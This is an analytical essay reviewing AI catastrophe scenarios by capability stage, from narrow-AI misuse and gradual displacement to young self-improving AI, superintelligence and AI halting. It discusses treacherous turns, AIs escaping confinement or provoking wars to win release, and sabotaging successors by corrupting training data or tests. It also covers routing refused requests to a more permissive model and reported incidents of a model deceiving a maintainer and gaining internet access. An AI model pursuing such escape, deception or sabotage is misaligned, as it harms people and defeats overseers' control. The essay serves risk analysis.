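Nuclear war is the clearest case of a modest AI failure with enormous effects. Because missiles arrive so quickly, military planners have made almost all the decisions in advance, and leaders may have only minutes to make the one that remains. Computer mistakes have been a main cause of past near misses. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, helped prevent a nuclear war by treating a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. An automated system that replaced people like Petrov could start a war without a hostile goal. Turchin and Denkenberger also imagined a strategic planning AI that recommended a disastrous way to "win", such as a pre-emptive strike. Either system would cause a war only if the people in charge trusted it too much, so the remedy is to give them more time and keep them involved in the decision.

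Narrow AI might instead give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world. It could do this by speeding up the development of other weapons or by strengthening the secret service of a nuclear superpower, which already has armed forces, information and money. Turchin and Denkenberger expected this advantage to be smaller than a superintelligence's, so the state might still have to fight a war to use it.

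If the state won, it might use AI surveillance to run an oppressive world government, which it could justify as protection against other global risks. A stable dictatorship does not easily fit their definition of catastrophe, since it is neither human extinction nor the end of civilisation. They included it because they thought such a society would be fragile and could collapse completely, as they believed very complex societies often do. That claim needs far more support than they gave it, because watching everyone might help a government to survive.

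Turchin returned to this scenario in 2021 and described the state as an amplifier of AI. A system that helps to run a government already has access to surveillance data, public money and weapons, and it doesn't have to escape from its creators if they keep giving it what it needs. Turchin found this route to catastrophe plausible because it does not depend on less probable events such as self-improvement or a treacherous turn. But he also thought the system might slowly drift from its rulers' aims and become autonomous. That would be an alignment problem, so the claim that alignment methods don't help with narrow AI is much stronger for malware and biological weapons than for automated government.

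### Slow displacement

Turchin and Denkenberger also described a catastrophe in which AI kills nobody directly. It begins when people lose their jobs and, with them, their sense of worth. Addictive AI entertainment draws them away from ordinary life, and they have fewer children. Meanwhile, machines produce goods and trade with one another, so the economy keeps growing without needing human workers or customers. Competition between businesses could produce this result without anyone intending it. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that humans might be in the position of an endangered species in about a hundred years if superintelligence never arrived or turned out not to be revolutionary.

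This scenario is hard to assign to a stage. The paper's table lists AI-driven unemployment under current narrow AI, a growing non-human economy under "robotic brains", and the replacement of humans by robots under human-level AI, which belongs to the young AI level. All three could be parts of one process. A nuclear war can be classified by how capable AI was when the war happened, but a decline that lasts a century may begin with one generation of AI and end with a very different one.

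*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, which come from abrupt, large-scale events, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until some event, which may be small, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, attackers can enter essential networks through insecure household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to manage. People who can't agree on basic facts, for instance, will find it harder to respond to an economic crisis. Kasirzadeh mainly discusses highly advanced AI because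 the existing debate does, but she notes that her argument also holds for narrower systems with extreme abilities in particular areas.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any single transformative advance in AI. Businesses would replace human workers and managers, AI-generated material would increasingly shape culture, and governments could function well without public participation. Institutions that no longer depended on people would have less reason to serve them. Unlike an accumulative catastrophe, which ends in a collapse that someone could date, this process may have no such event. It might become irreversible while everything still appeared to be working.

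Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out opposition. They include positive feedback, in which each harm makes others worse, but no negative feedback to slow the process. In real societies, people notice what is happening and organise, strike, vote and sometimes fight. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely. Jedlička therefore expects a much less regular path, on which displacement might stop, reverse or suddenly accelerate.

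This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. It applies most strongly to unemployment, which people notice, and less to the gradual transfer of decisions to software, which they may welcome because each step is convenient. Opposition also does not make the outcome safe, since a violent conflict over AI might do more damage than the displacement that provoked it.

A stage-based scheme can still include slow displacement if it records when the process starts, when people lose the power to reverse it, and when it ends. An economy might come to depend on narrow AI, become impossible to return to human control after human-level AI arrives, and lose its last human participants much later. The end date is the least useful of the three for planning prevention. The paper was therefore right to list displacement under narrow AI, even if most of the harm would come later.

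### Whether these systems are still "narrow"

Today's general-purpose models are too broad to count as narrow AI, but attackers use them as tools, much as Turchin and Denkenberger expected people to use narrow systems. People who misused Anthropic's models, including the attackers it described, used the same family of systems to break into networks, draft scientific grant applications and prepare documents for buying restricted goods, none of which required the models to improve themselves.

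Turchin and Denkenberger had partly anticipated this. They discussed human-level AI that does not improve itself alongside narrow AI, and thought that many of its risks would be similar, including sophisticated viruses and faster progress in dangerous science. They also described ransomware (malware that extorts money from its victims) that uses the proceeds to pay people to give it new abilities. Their table calls this ransomware "self-improving" but places it under narrow AI, which makes sense only because it would have to buy its improvements from humans.

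The important boundary for these catastrophes is whether the AI still depends on people to direct or improve it. "Narrow" is a misleading name for the systems below that boundary, because they now include general-purpose models. Turchin and Denkenberger were somewhat reassured by the limits of malware that affects a single domain. Those limits offer less protection now than they did in 2018, because a general-purpose model can help the same attacker with many kinds of target.

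General-purpose models also weaken the claim that alignment methods are useless at this level. Unlike a simple virus, a general-purpose model can be trained to refuse harmful requests, and developers can add separate programs that block dangerous conversations. These measures work only while attackers have to use the protected model. One of Anthropic's biological cases involved a platform that served researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform automatically sent it to a more permissive model from another company. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the operator regained access within days.

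## Young AI: catastrophes while a system is improving itself

Turchin and Denkenberger expected the danger from AI to peak between the first self-improving system and the point when one or more AIs gained global power. During most of that period the AI would be "young", meaning weak compared with what it would become and under strong time pressure.

Time pressure depends on an AI's circumstances as well as its capability. The same program would face much less pressure if it had no rivals, or if its owners did not want to turn it off. Predicting how young AIs behave therefore depends partly on predicting what the people and machines around them will do.

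### From vulnerability to violence

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger begin their argument by listing the AI's enemies: its owners, nation states, other teams that might build a rival, and any rival AIs that already exist. One rival might be almost identical to the AI itself. If an AI escaped, its owners would probably still have its source code, so they could start a second copy and order it to hunt down the first.

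An AI in this position has reason to seek safety and power before anything else. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would share certain subgoals, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. An AI that people have switched off can't make paperclips or cure diseases. Turchin and Denkenberger added that an AI with rivals would also need the means to defeat them. They compared this to civilians putting on uniforms in wartime. A paperclip maximizer and a benevolent AI would behave almost alike for a while, despite their different goals.

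According to this argument, an AI that could build its own microscopic machines could probably take over the world without killing anyone. A young AI could not build such machines, so it would have to rely on simpler methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, making a fairly basic biological weapon or releasing a narrow AI virus. It would also have little time to plan, which makes a brutal plan more likely because it takes less computation than an elegant one.

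Turchin and Denkenberger described several catastrophes of this kind. An AI still in confinement might cause a nuclear war so that its operators would release it to help them win, or it might falsely predict a disaster that only it could prevent. Even an AI that can only give advice might do great harm. In an example from Stanisław Lem, people ask an AI to stop population growth, and it recommends a toothpaste and a treatment for baldness. Each is harmless alone, but together they activate a dangerous combination of genes.

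After escaping, an AI might kill people to remove the threat they posed or to stop other teams from building rivals. It might also understand people so badly that it preferred a simpler world without them. It might enslave some of them to build what it needed, or threaten everyone with a doomsday weapon. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that a benevolent AI might also make such a threat, even if it expected to have to carry it out 99% of the time. The gamble would be worthwhile only if the AI valued victory more than 99 times as much as it valued avoiding human extinction.

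### Where the argument is weak

An AI has reason to avoid being switched off only if its goals extend beyond its current task. Drexler's (2019) report *Reframing Superintelligence* points out that a system built for a bounded task with a time limit has no need to preserve itself or gather resources, however intelligent it is. A translation program could know a great deal about the world and use that knowledge only to translate the next sentence.

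Turchin and Denkenberger partly allowed for this. They restricted their claim to AIs that aim at their own long-term existence or have goals covering at least the whole Earth, and thought that an AI with no interest in world domination would have little effect on global events. So only some young AIs would behave as they described, and they did not estimate how many. They also argued that an AI with other goals would have to adopt military goals or lose to a rival that did, but this is true only if the contest is winner-takes-all.

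The claim that benevolent and indifferent AIs would behave alike also depends on how likely the AI is to win without violence. Suppose a peaceful plan has a 60% chance of success and a violent one has a 70% chance. A paperclip maximizer would choose the violent plan. A benevolent AI would have to decide whether the extra ten percentage points of success were worth the deaths. It would choose violence only if it valued victory so highly that present lives counted for very little, or if the peaceful plan were close to hopeless. Turchin and Denkenberger conceded that a benevolent AI might choose a less harmful route if this did not endanger its success.

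Crude methods would also endanger the AI that used them. An AI's computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people provide. A nuclear war or a lethal pandemic would soon cut off the supply. Turchin and Denkenberger recognised that staging a global catastrophe would help an AI only if it had an independent source of energy and a safe location. But an AI that could run power stations and repair its own hardware would have robots and factories, and probably better options than a nuclear war. Exterminating people may be an AI's best option, and one it could survive, only within a narrow range of ability. Outside that range, a hurried AI might still make a terrible mistake, or use threats and smaller disasters that left its own supplies intact.

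Turchin and Denkenberger themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that an AI that rebels early has to escape and improve itself at the same time, and these tasks conflict. Escaping requires a small, agile program that monitors its surroundings, whereas self-improvement requires a larger program that spends a long time examining itself. Rebelling also makes enemies of the AI's owners, who could otherwise have helped it if a change to its code made it halt. If many teams are building AI, the team whose AI cooperates with it will probably advance fastest.

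They concluded that a hard takeoff was more likely to come from a cooperative AI. If such an AI turned against its owners only after becoming superintelligent, it would have little need for crude methods. The treacherous turn would then belong to the mature level, and the jailed and hidden sublevels might never occur.

Time pressure would remain, but the AI and its owners would now face it together, since both would want to beat rival projects. Turchin and Denkenberger expected these owners to be military or military-minded, because such people would be the most interested in using AI to gain power. Violence in this period might then come from people using an obedient AI, and preventing it would depend on controlling those people. An AI waiting to turn on its owners would also look the same as a loyal one, so they could infer little from its good behaviour.

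### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, also questions whether an AI able to improve itself would do so. People fear a more capable AI because it might not share their goals and they might not be able to control it. An AI deciding whether to create a more capable successor has the same reasons to fear it.

In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on. Copying the original's goal into the successor might not solve the problem, because the two AIs will compete for materials if each counts only the paperclips it makes itself.

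The first AI could instead make both systems maximise a single shared count. But training can leave an AI with goals that differ from the one its developers specified. Salib compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but made them desire food and sex for their own sake. The first AI might have learned to value collecting steel, while its successor might discover that aluminium makes cheaper paperclips. To pass on its actual goals, the first AI would need to work out how its own network represents them. Humans have not solved this problem, which is a large part of alignment.

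Whether an AI would act on this fear depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and passing its own goals on to a successor. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks that recognising the danger will probably come first, because most people can understand the danger, very few can do advanced AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Such an AI would refuse to improve itself until it knew how to do so safely. Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at about human ability, unless people push it further against the AIs' wishes. He worries most about a narrow system that is excellent at AI research but has no awareness of its own goals.

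Commenters on his essay replied that many improvements carry little risk. An AI could run on faster processors, train narrow systems for particular jobs, or make temporary copies of itself and then delete them. Salib answered that safer improvements were less likely to transform an AI's abilities. But these improvements can add up, even if he is right about each one separately. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, listed around 30 aspects of itself that an AI might improve, from its hardware to its goals, and thought the gains could multiply. Thirty improvements of 10% each would then make a system about 17 times better. They expected this to be enough for a mild form of superintelligence, even without recursive self-improvement.

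Time pressure weakens Salib's argument further. An AI that believes a successor would have a 30% chance of abandoning its goals should wait if it is safe as it is. But if it has a 50% chance of being switched off unless it becomes stronger, creating the successor is the better gamble. Salib accepts that a race could push AIs into improving against their own interests, but he thinks they might coordinate better than people do, for example by showing one another their code. Turchin and Denkenberger had considered the same idea and objected that an AI could fake its code.

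AI progress did not level off, although Salib predicted it would. The leading models can explain the argument for fearing a successor, but they still help to build their successors. This is weak evidence of what an independent AI would do, because people choose to continue the research and train the models to assist. But it shows that progress can continue once AI can understand the danger. An AI's reluctance would matter only if the AI could act on it. Salib suggests that it might do so by, for example, corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code, which would look to the researchers much like a treacherous turn.

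### How close the rivals would be

A young AI is under time pressure partly because a second one may soon appear. Turchin and Denkenberger assumed that about 100 teams were trying to build general AI and that their successes would be spread evenly over two years, which gives a gap of about seven days between successes. In their work on military AI, they assumed 1,000 teams and a single year, which gives about eight hours, though they acknowledged that most of those teams were working on narrow AI.

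Turchin and Denkenberger thought seven days might be too short for the first AI to gain a decisive lead, because it would have to test each new version of itself. In their example, a chess programmer has to play a new version of a program against the old one more than 10,000 times to confirm that it is 1% better, which takes a home computer about a day. Confirming this with confidence would actually take several times as many games. If there are no draws, two equally good programs would produce a result at least as favourable to the new version as 5,050 wins to 4,950 about one time in six. They concluded that many takeoffs would happen at once and that the result would be "highly chaotic".

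The gap depends heavily on the number of teams. If n teams succeed at random times within 730 days, their successes divide the period into n + 1 intervals. All the intervals have the same expected length, so the average gap between the first success and the second is 730/(n + 1) days. This is 7.2 days with 100 teams, which is close to the original estimate, and about 122 days with five.

| Teams | Average gap between first and second | Chance that the second succeeds within a week of the first | Chance that it does so within 30 days |
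|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 122 days | 5% | 19% |
| 10 | 66 days | 9% | 34% |
| 100 | 7 days | 62% | 98% |

A small number of players is more realistic, because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves counted only about ten main players, alongside roughly 100 smaller groups and perhaps thousands of individuals. Their estimate assumes that a small start-up is as likely as Google to succeed first.

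Whether a four-month gap prevents simultaneous takeoffs depends on how long a takeoff lasts. If it lasted several years, all five teams would probably be involved, but if it lasted a few weeks, the first would probably finish before the second began. With only a few serious teams, several competing AIs are likely only in a slow takeoff. The many simultaneous hard takeoffs that Turchin and Denkenberger predict would require both many teams and a close race between them.

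The calculation also assumes that the teams succeed independently, which they might not. A team that learned of a rival's success might launch its own AI before it was ready, which would make the gap much shorter. Turchin and Denkenberger pointed to the invention of the telephone, when two inventors filed for patents within hours of each other. But even a short gap could be decisive if progress were fast enough. A leader four months ahead of a rival on the same path would be about 26% more capable if capability doubled every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubled every month.

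Turchin and Denkenberger thought that if several AIs took off together, the AIs would either share the world or fight until one of them, or a small group, controlled it. They might fight through cyberattacks or economic competition, but a physical war would be the most dangerous for people, who could die from its side effects. An AI that cared about people might put them in more danger, because an indifferent rival could threaten to release a deadly virus unless the first AI surrendered. Two benevolent AIs might also go to war over different ideas of what was good for humanity.

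Turchin and Denkenberger expected that in a slow takeoff with a few competitors, AIs would merge with existing states and perhaps inherit their borders and values. The result might resemble the Cold War, which they described as only partly stable because each side keeps hoping to win. This would be less chaotic than a struggle among a hundred escaped programs, but the AIs would have armies and nuclear weapons from the start, so they would not need to improvise crude weapons.

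### Improvement without a self-improving agent

The scenarios so far involve an AI that rewrites itself, but Drexler described how AI could speed up its own development without such a system. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as developing training algorithms, designing tests and designing chips, and none of them requires an AI that can do everything. As AI takes over more of these tasks, research becomes faster, including research into automating the remaining ones. Progress could become extremely rapid even if each AI stayed fixed once its developers had released it. This process could also produce an agent that transforms itself.

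In Drexler's account, there is no obvious young AI because improvement comes from the whole research system, so no single program has to protect itself to keep improving. By the time someone built a dangerous agent, others would already have highly capable AI services that they could use to contain it. Drexler still expected misuse, accidents and economic disruption to arrive sooner than people thought, and warned that advanced AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

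Events have supported about half of Drexler's account. At the leading companies, improvement comes from a large research process in which people and AI share the work. But much of that AI now consists of general-purpose agents, which Drexler thought would not be needed. Many copies of one model may be working in the same laboratory, so a flaw in that model could affect many parts of the research at once.

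*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for both kinds of process. It finds that how fast they could go depends a lot on the "generation time", the time it takes to complete one round of improvement. It discusses a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AIs work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the model predicts infinite speed.

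Speed never becomes infinite if there is a limit to how short a round can be. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months. After four years, the computers are 32 times as fast as they were at the start, and their speed then doubles every three months. Some limit is very likely in practice, because training models, running experiments and making chips all take time. Progress could still accelerate if each round brought a larger gain than the last.

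A minimum generation time would be especially bad for an AI in hiding. If each round of self-improvement took two months in a large data centre, the AI would have to conceal that much computing for two months to complete one. Its former owners, meanwhile, could continue the same research openly. This is another reason to think an AI would do better by cooperating than by escaping early.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

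METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed outside estimate of how quickly AI is improving at a leading company and how much of the acceleration comes from AI itself. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

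The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this version might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

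METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the rate would have risen by about 20% without AI. On this simple calculation, AI is making progress about two-thirds faster than it would otherwise be.

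For a doubled rate of progress to become an intelligence explosion, better models would have to keep increasing the rate. If it stayed at twice its earlier level, Anthropic would make two years of progress every year but would not accelerate any further. METR saw forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks that bear on this question, but Anthropic redacted them and most of the other evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. The published figures therefore cannot show whether the process has passed the critical point Yudkowsky described.

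Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed. He writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that there are no clear bottlenecks. The assessment gives only limited support for the second claim, because METR's analysis of the bottlenecks is not public. His point that the acceleration surprised well-informed people is better supported. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

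METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for accelerated progress. In the 2018 scheme, the start of self-improvement leads into a dangerous struggle for control, but METR considered the immediate risk low even though AI was already speeding up its own development at Anthropic.

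### Traits that arrived separately

Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that before an AI begins improving itself, it must have a model of itself, be able to read and rewrite its own code, and conclude that its final goal requires self-improvement. They thought a treacherous turn could happen when it reached that conclusion. Today's models can do much of the technical work of improving AI, but they do it because their developers tell them to. An AI can therefore contribute to its own improvement without a goal that would lead it to rebel.

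Other traits of a young AI have appeared without any attempt at self-improvement. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute said its investigations had not found evidence of real-world harm. The model deceived an outsider, as a hidden AI might, but during an exercise its testers had set up. In the autumn, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The model had partly escaped its confinement, but people noticed and were able to stop the work.

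In the 2018 scheme, an AI begins to improve itself, turns against its creators and then escapes. In 2026, AI sped up research, deceived an outsider and breached its confinement, but in separate episodes, none of which led to the others. The worst catastrophes of this stage require a combination of these traits. A model that escapes but cannot improve or maintain itself is closer to the malware of the narrow AI level. If a model speeds up research under supervision, people can still intervene, but they have less time to do so.

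These incidents are weaker evidence of how a more careful AI would behave, because people are most likely to discover misconduct when an AI is clumsy or has no reason to hide it. An AI that was cooperating only until it could safely rebel would avoid causing such incidents. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that a single unaligned AI involved in research could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it. It might do this by altering training data or weakening the tests that would reveal a successor's real goals. It would still face Salib's problem of how to pass on its goals. If it solved that problem, it would need neither an escape nor a crude weapon, and people might not discover what it had done until its successors were far more powerful.

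## Mature superintelligence and the halting of the systems it runs

An AI that has gained global power no longer has to hide or hurry. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, young AIs behave similarly whatever their goals. Once an AI has no serious rivals, it can use its resources for its final goal, and that goal determines what happens to people.

A mature superintelligence would still have some need for safety. People who had built one AI might build another, so it would have a reason to stop them even if it cared nothing for Earth. Surveillance alone might be enough for this, whereas a young AI might have to start a war.

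### What its goals would mean for people

An AI in power might have no interest in people. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined one that moves its work into space and leaves a lesser system behind to prevent people from building rival AIs or space weapons. Life on Earth would at first continue much as before, but the AI might later build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, and leave Earth in the dark. Even if it left the solar system, people still couldn't use advanced AI against other dangers, such as engineered viruses, and if they couldn't leave Earth, they would have no good defence against asteroids.

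Turchin and Denkenberger suggested persuading a mature superintelligence that preserving humanity has a small positive value. Even a very small value might be enough for it to let sunlight reach Earth. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI could leave a gap in its Dyson sphere and lose almost no energy.

An AI would give up far more by sparing the planet, because it might want Earth as raw material. Turchin and Denkenberger thought an AI was less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers had supposed, since living people could be useful to it for many reasons. But water, volcanoes and life have concentrated Earth's rare elements into rich deposits, and asteroids are a good source of only some of these elements. Earth also has slightly more mass than the other rocky planets combined. The paper gives it only about half their combined mass,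 so the correct figure strengthens the argument. An AI confined to the inner solar system would give up about half of the rocky material there by leaving Earth alone. It would depend on Earth less as it spread, so this danger is probably greatest early in its expansion.

Someone might also build an AI to be cruel. In the paper's example, a hacker creates an AI to kill or torture everyone. As with weapons built with narrow AI, better alignment methods would not prevent this and might help the hacker. Nobody could stop an AI that already ran the world, however, whereas the makers of those weapons can usually call them off.

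In the remaining failures, the designers have good intentions but might misstate their goal. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI meant to make people happy measures its success by counting smiles. It could get the highest count by covering the universe with printed smiley faces, which would not require any people.

To avoid such mistakes, designers might leave the goal unstated and have the AI work out what people value. Under Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", for example, the AI would aim at what people would want if they had more time and intelligence. But an AI can draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined one that learns human values from the most popular television series, which at the time was *Game of Thrones*, and builds a paradise modeled on it. People enjoy watching wars that they would hate to live through, and the AI would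 have to recognize the difference. Because the goal was never stated, the designers couldn't fix this error by rewording the goal. They would have to choose better evidence or keep the power to overrule the AI's conclusions.

### How an AI that has won could stop

The AI keeps working in all these scenarios, but it halts in Turchin and Denkenberger's last group of catastrophes. Critical infrastructure and brain implants might then fail, along with any protection against other AIs, but military drones might carry on unsupervised and start a war.

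Halting is mainly a danger with AIs that look after people. If a paperclip maximizer stopped while people were still alive, they would be better off, provided that its factories stopped too. A benevolent AI would give people good reasons to rely on it, so its failure could do more harm.

The idea goes back to Turchin's 2015 post, *A Map*, and before that to the Russian-language blog hitthelimit. In Turchin's simplified version, the blogger argued that an AI improving itself would eventually be able to solve any problem in a finite time, so it would complete its goals, whatever they were, and stop. The blogger thought this might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe, but Turchin did not think it was a complete explanation.

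He also raised the objection that many goals have no end. An AI told to protect people, for example, would never finish the job. Turchin replied that it might find a way to ensure that the goal would still be achieved after it stopped. He conceded that halting would then be no threat to humanity, as long as the goal was well formulated. This concession removes most of the danger from the original argument, because an AI that stops only when its work is safe to leave has not failed. Cases in which the AI breaks down or loses its reason to continue are more worrying.

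### Technical causes

Some faults begin in the hardware. If a single atom decays in the wrong place, it could flip a bit in the AI's description of its own goal. Engineers typically guard against such random faults by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 3 in a million. But this method works only if the faults are independent, so it can't correct a programming error that was copied into all three versions.

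An AI that rewrites its own code can create new errors. Turchin and Denkenberger pointed out that a program may crash if it changes the instructions it is currently following, so an AI would edit a copy of itself instead. It could then shut itself down and start the copy, but the copy might not start properly, and the AI might lose control of its surroundings in the meantime. Running both versions at once would avoid this gap but leave two AIs of similar power, one of which would have to be switched off. The new version might resist if the old one judged its performance poor, or the old version might refuse to be replaced. Turchin and Denkenberger called this choice the "halting-rebellion tradeoff".

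Small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a fatal bug, an AI has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them. If a backup rescues it from 99 out of every 100 fatal bugs, its chance of survival rises to 99%. The total risk also depends on whether rewriting becomes safer with practice. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the total never reaches 2%, however many rewrites there are. Turchin and Denkenberger expected rewriting to become riskier, because a more complex program has more possible states to test. Adding ten on-off settings multiplies the number of states by about a thousand.

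An AI that has already won, however, has little reason to take the risk. By a simple rule from Turchin and Denkenberger, an AI that is trying to take over should leave itself alone if its present chance of success is greater than its chance after extensive self-improvement, multiplied by its chance of surviving the process. For example, an AI with a 50% chance of success now might have a 90% chance once improved, but only a 50% chance of surviving the improvement. Improving first would lower its overall chance to 45%, so it should stay as it is. Turchin and Denkenberger expected an AI already in power to prefer slow, safe changes, so bugs from hasty rewriting are more of a threat to young AIs.

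A mature AI could still have bugs left by its first programmers, even if it made no changes at all. The paper calls these "sleeping" bugs when they cause no trouble until the system is very large or meets unusual conditions.

Parts of the AI might also come into conflict. The paper's one historical example is Eurisko, an early self-improving program described in 1984. According to the paper, a rule that kept copying itself killed the program. In a larger system, subgoals might compete for resources, or a distant part might stop obeying. If an AI had a colony 100 light years away, an order to stop a revolt there would arrive a century after it was sent. A less centralised design would better survive the failure of any one part, but make wars between the parts more likely.

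### Whether an AI that doubted its goals would stop

Turchin's other route to halting is philosophical. In *A Map*, he argued that no set of facts about the world can establish what anyone ought to do. People keep going anyway because evolution gave them pain, instincts and emotions, which logic can't override. An AI that could edit its own source code would have no such protection. If it decided that its goals were arbitrary, it might conclude that the "best optimization of a meaningless task is to stop its implementation", or even simplify its goals to nothing.

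Turchin and Denkenberger later collected other ideas that might stop an AI, which they called "philosophical landmines". An AI's goals might contradict one another or be unreachable. For example, an AI told to make people immortal might conclude that it can never succeed because the universe will end. An AI might also decide that the universe already contains infinite value, so nothing it does can change the total. It might even doubt its own existence, or suspect that it is in a simulation and try to please the simulation's owners.

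The argument that an AI would halt is most convincing for an AI designed to question its goals. Its designers might want it to give up any goal it can't justify, so that it could correct their mistakes. If it then found that no goal could be justified, it would have no goals left to pursue. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise thought that halting was especially likely in an AI able to modify its goals. They also described a less philosophical way this could happen, in which the AI learns to set its own measure of success to the maximum and loses interest in everything else.

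An AI needs some standard by which to reject a goal, and it is hard to see where a standard that favours stopping would come from. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers deleting its goal because the goal is arbitrary. It will judge this plan, like every other, by the number of paperclips that result, so the plan will score badly. The AI may agree that paperclips have no deeper importance and still pursue them, just as many people accept that their love of music is an accident of evolution and go on listening to it.

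The arguments from unreachable goals have a similar gap. If immortality is impossible and only immortality counts, then every action scores zero, but so does stopping. If the universe contains infinite value whatever the AI does, stopping is again no better than continuing. In both cases the options tie, and what the AI does next depends on how its designers told it to break ties. It would stop if it preferred to save energy, but that preference is itself a goal that has apparently survived the AI's doubts.

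Contradictory goals are a problem mainly for an AI that treats them as absolute rules. "Never restrict anyone" and "never let anyone come to harm" will conflict almost immediately. An AI that weighs the goals against each other can compromise, as people do, although it may choose a bad compromise.

The timing also counts against a philosophical halt at a late stage. The thought that facts don't imply duties is simple enough that Turchin had it as a teenager. An AI that was going to stop because of it would probably do so in the laboratory, long before anyone depended on the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger's best reply is that a far more intelligent AI may discover problems too difficult for humans to imagine. This is possible, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to respond by stopping rather than doing something else.

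On balance, an AI built to act only on goals it can justify might stop the systems it runs, but most other AIs would not. Designers could reduce the risk by giving the AI duties it must carry out even while it doubts its goals, such as keeping the power on.

### What Turing's result shows

In work published in 1937, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turchin and Denkenberger concluded from this theorem that nobody, including the AI itself, can predict whether or when an AI will halt, but the theorem does not imply this.

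Suppose someone had a perfect checker that could determine whether any given program would stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. Either way the checker is wrong, so no checker can be perfect.

This proves that every checker fails on some programs, but not that any particular program is impossible to check. It is easy to tell that a program that prints one word and ends will stop, and that one that only counts upwards without limit won't. A harder case is a very short program that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Mathematicians tried for decades without settling whether it stops for every starting number. An AI might be like any of these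 programs. Its designers could also build it from parts whose behaviour they can prove, avoiding the hard cases where possible.

Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no outside input and makes no random choices, then within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. So in principle, one could always find out whether it halts by watching for long enough. In practice this is hopeless, since 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The real obstacle to predicting an AI is its size and complexity, as Turchin and Denkenberger themselves argued when they discussed testing.

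They also used "halt" in a broader sense than Turing did. As they noted, an AI caught in an endless loop would seem to have halted, but in Turing's sense such a program never halts. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends the impossibility to almost any question about what programs do, including whether they loop in this way. The theorem therefore covers the broader sense of "halt", but it has the same limit, because it also concerns procedures that must work for all programs.

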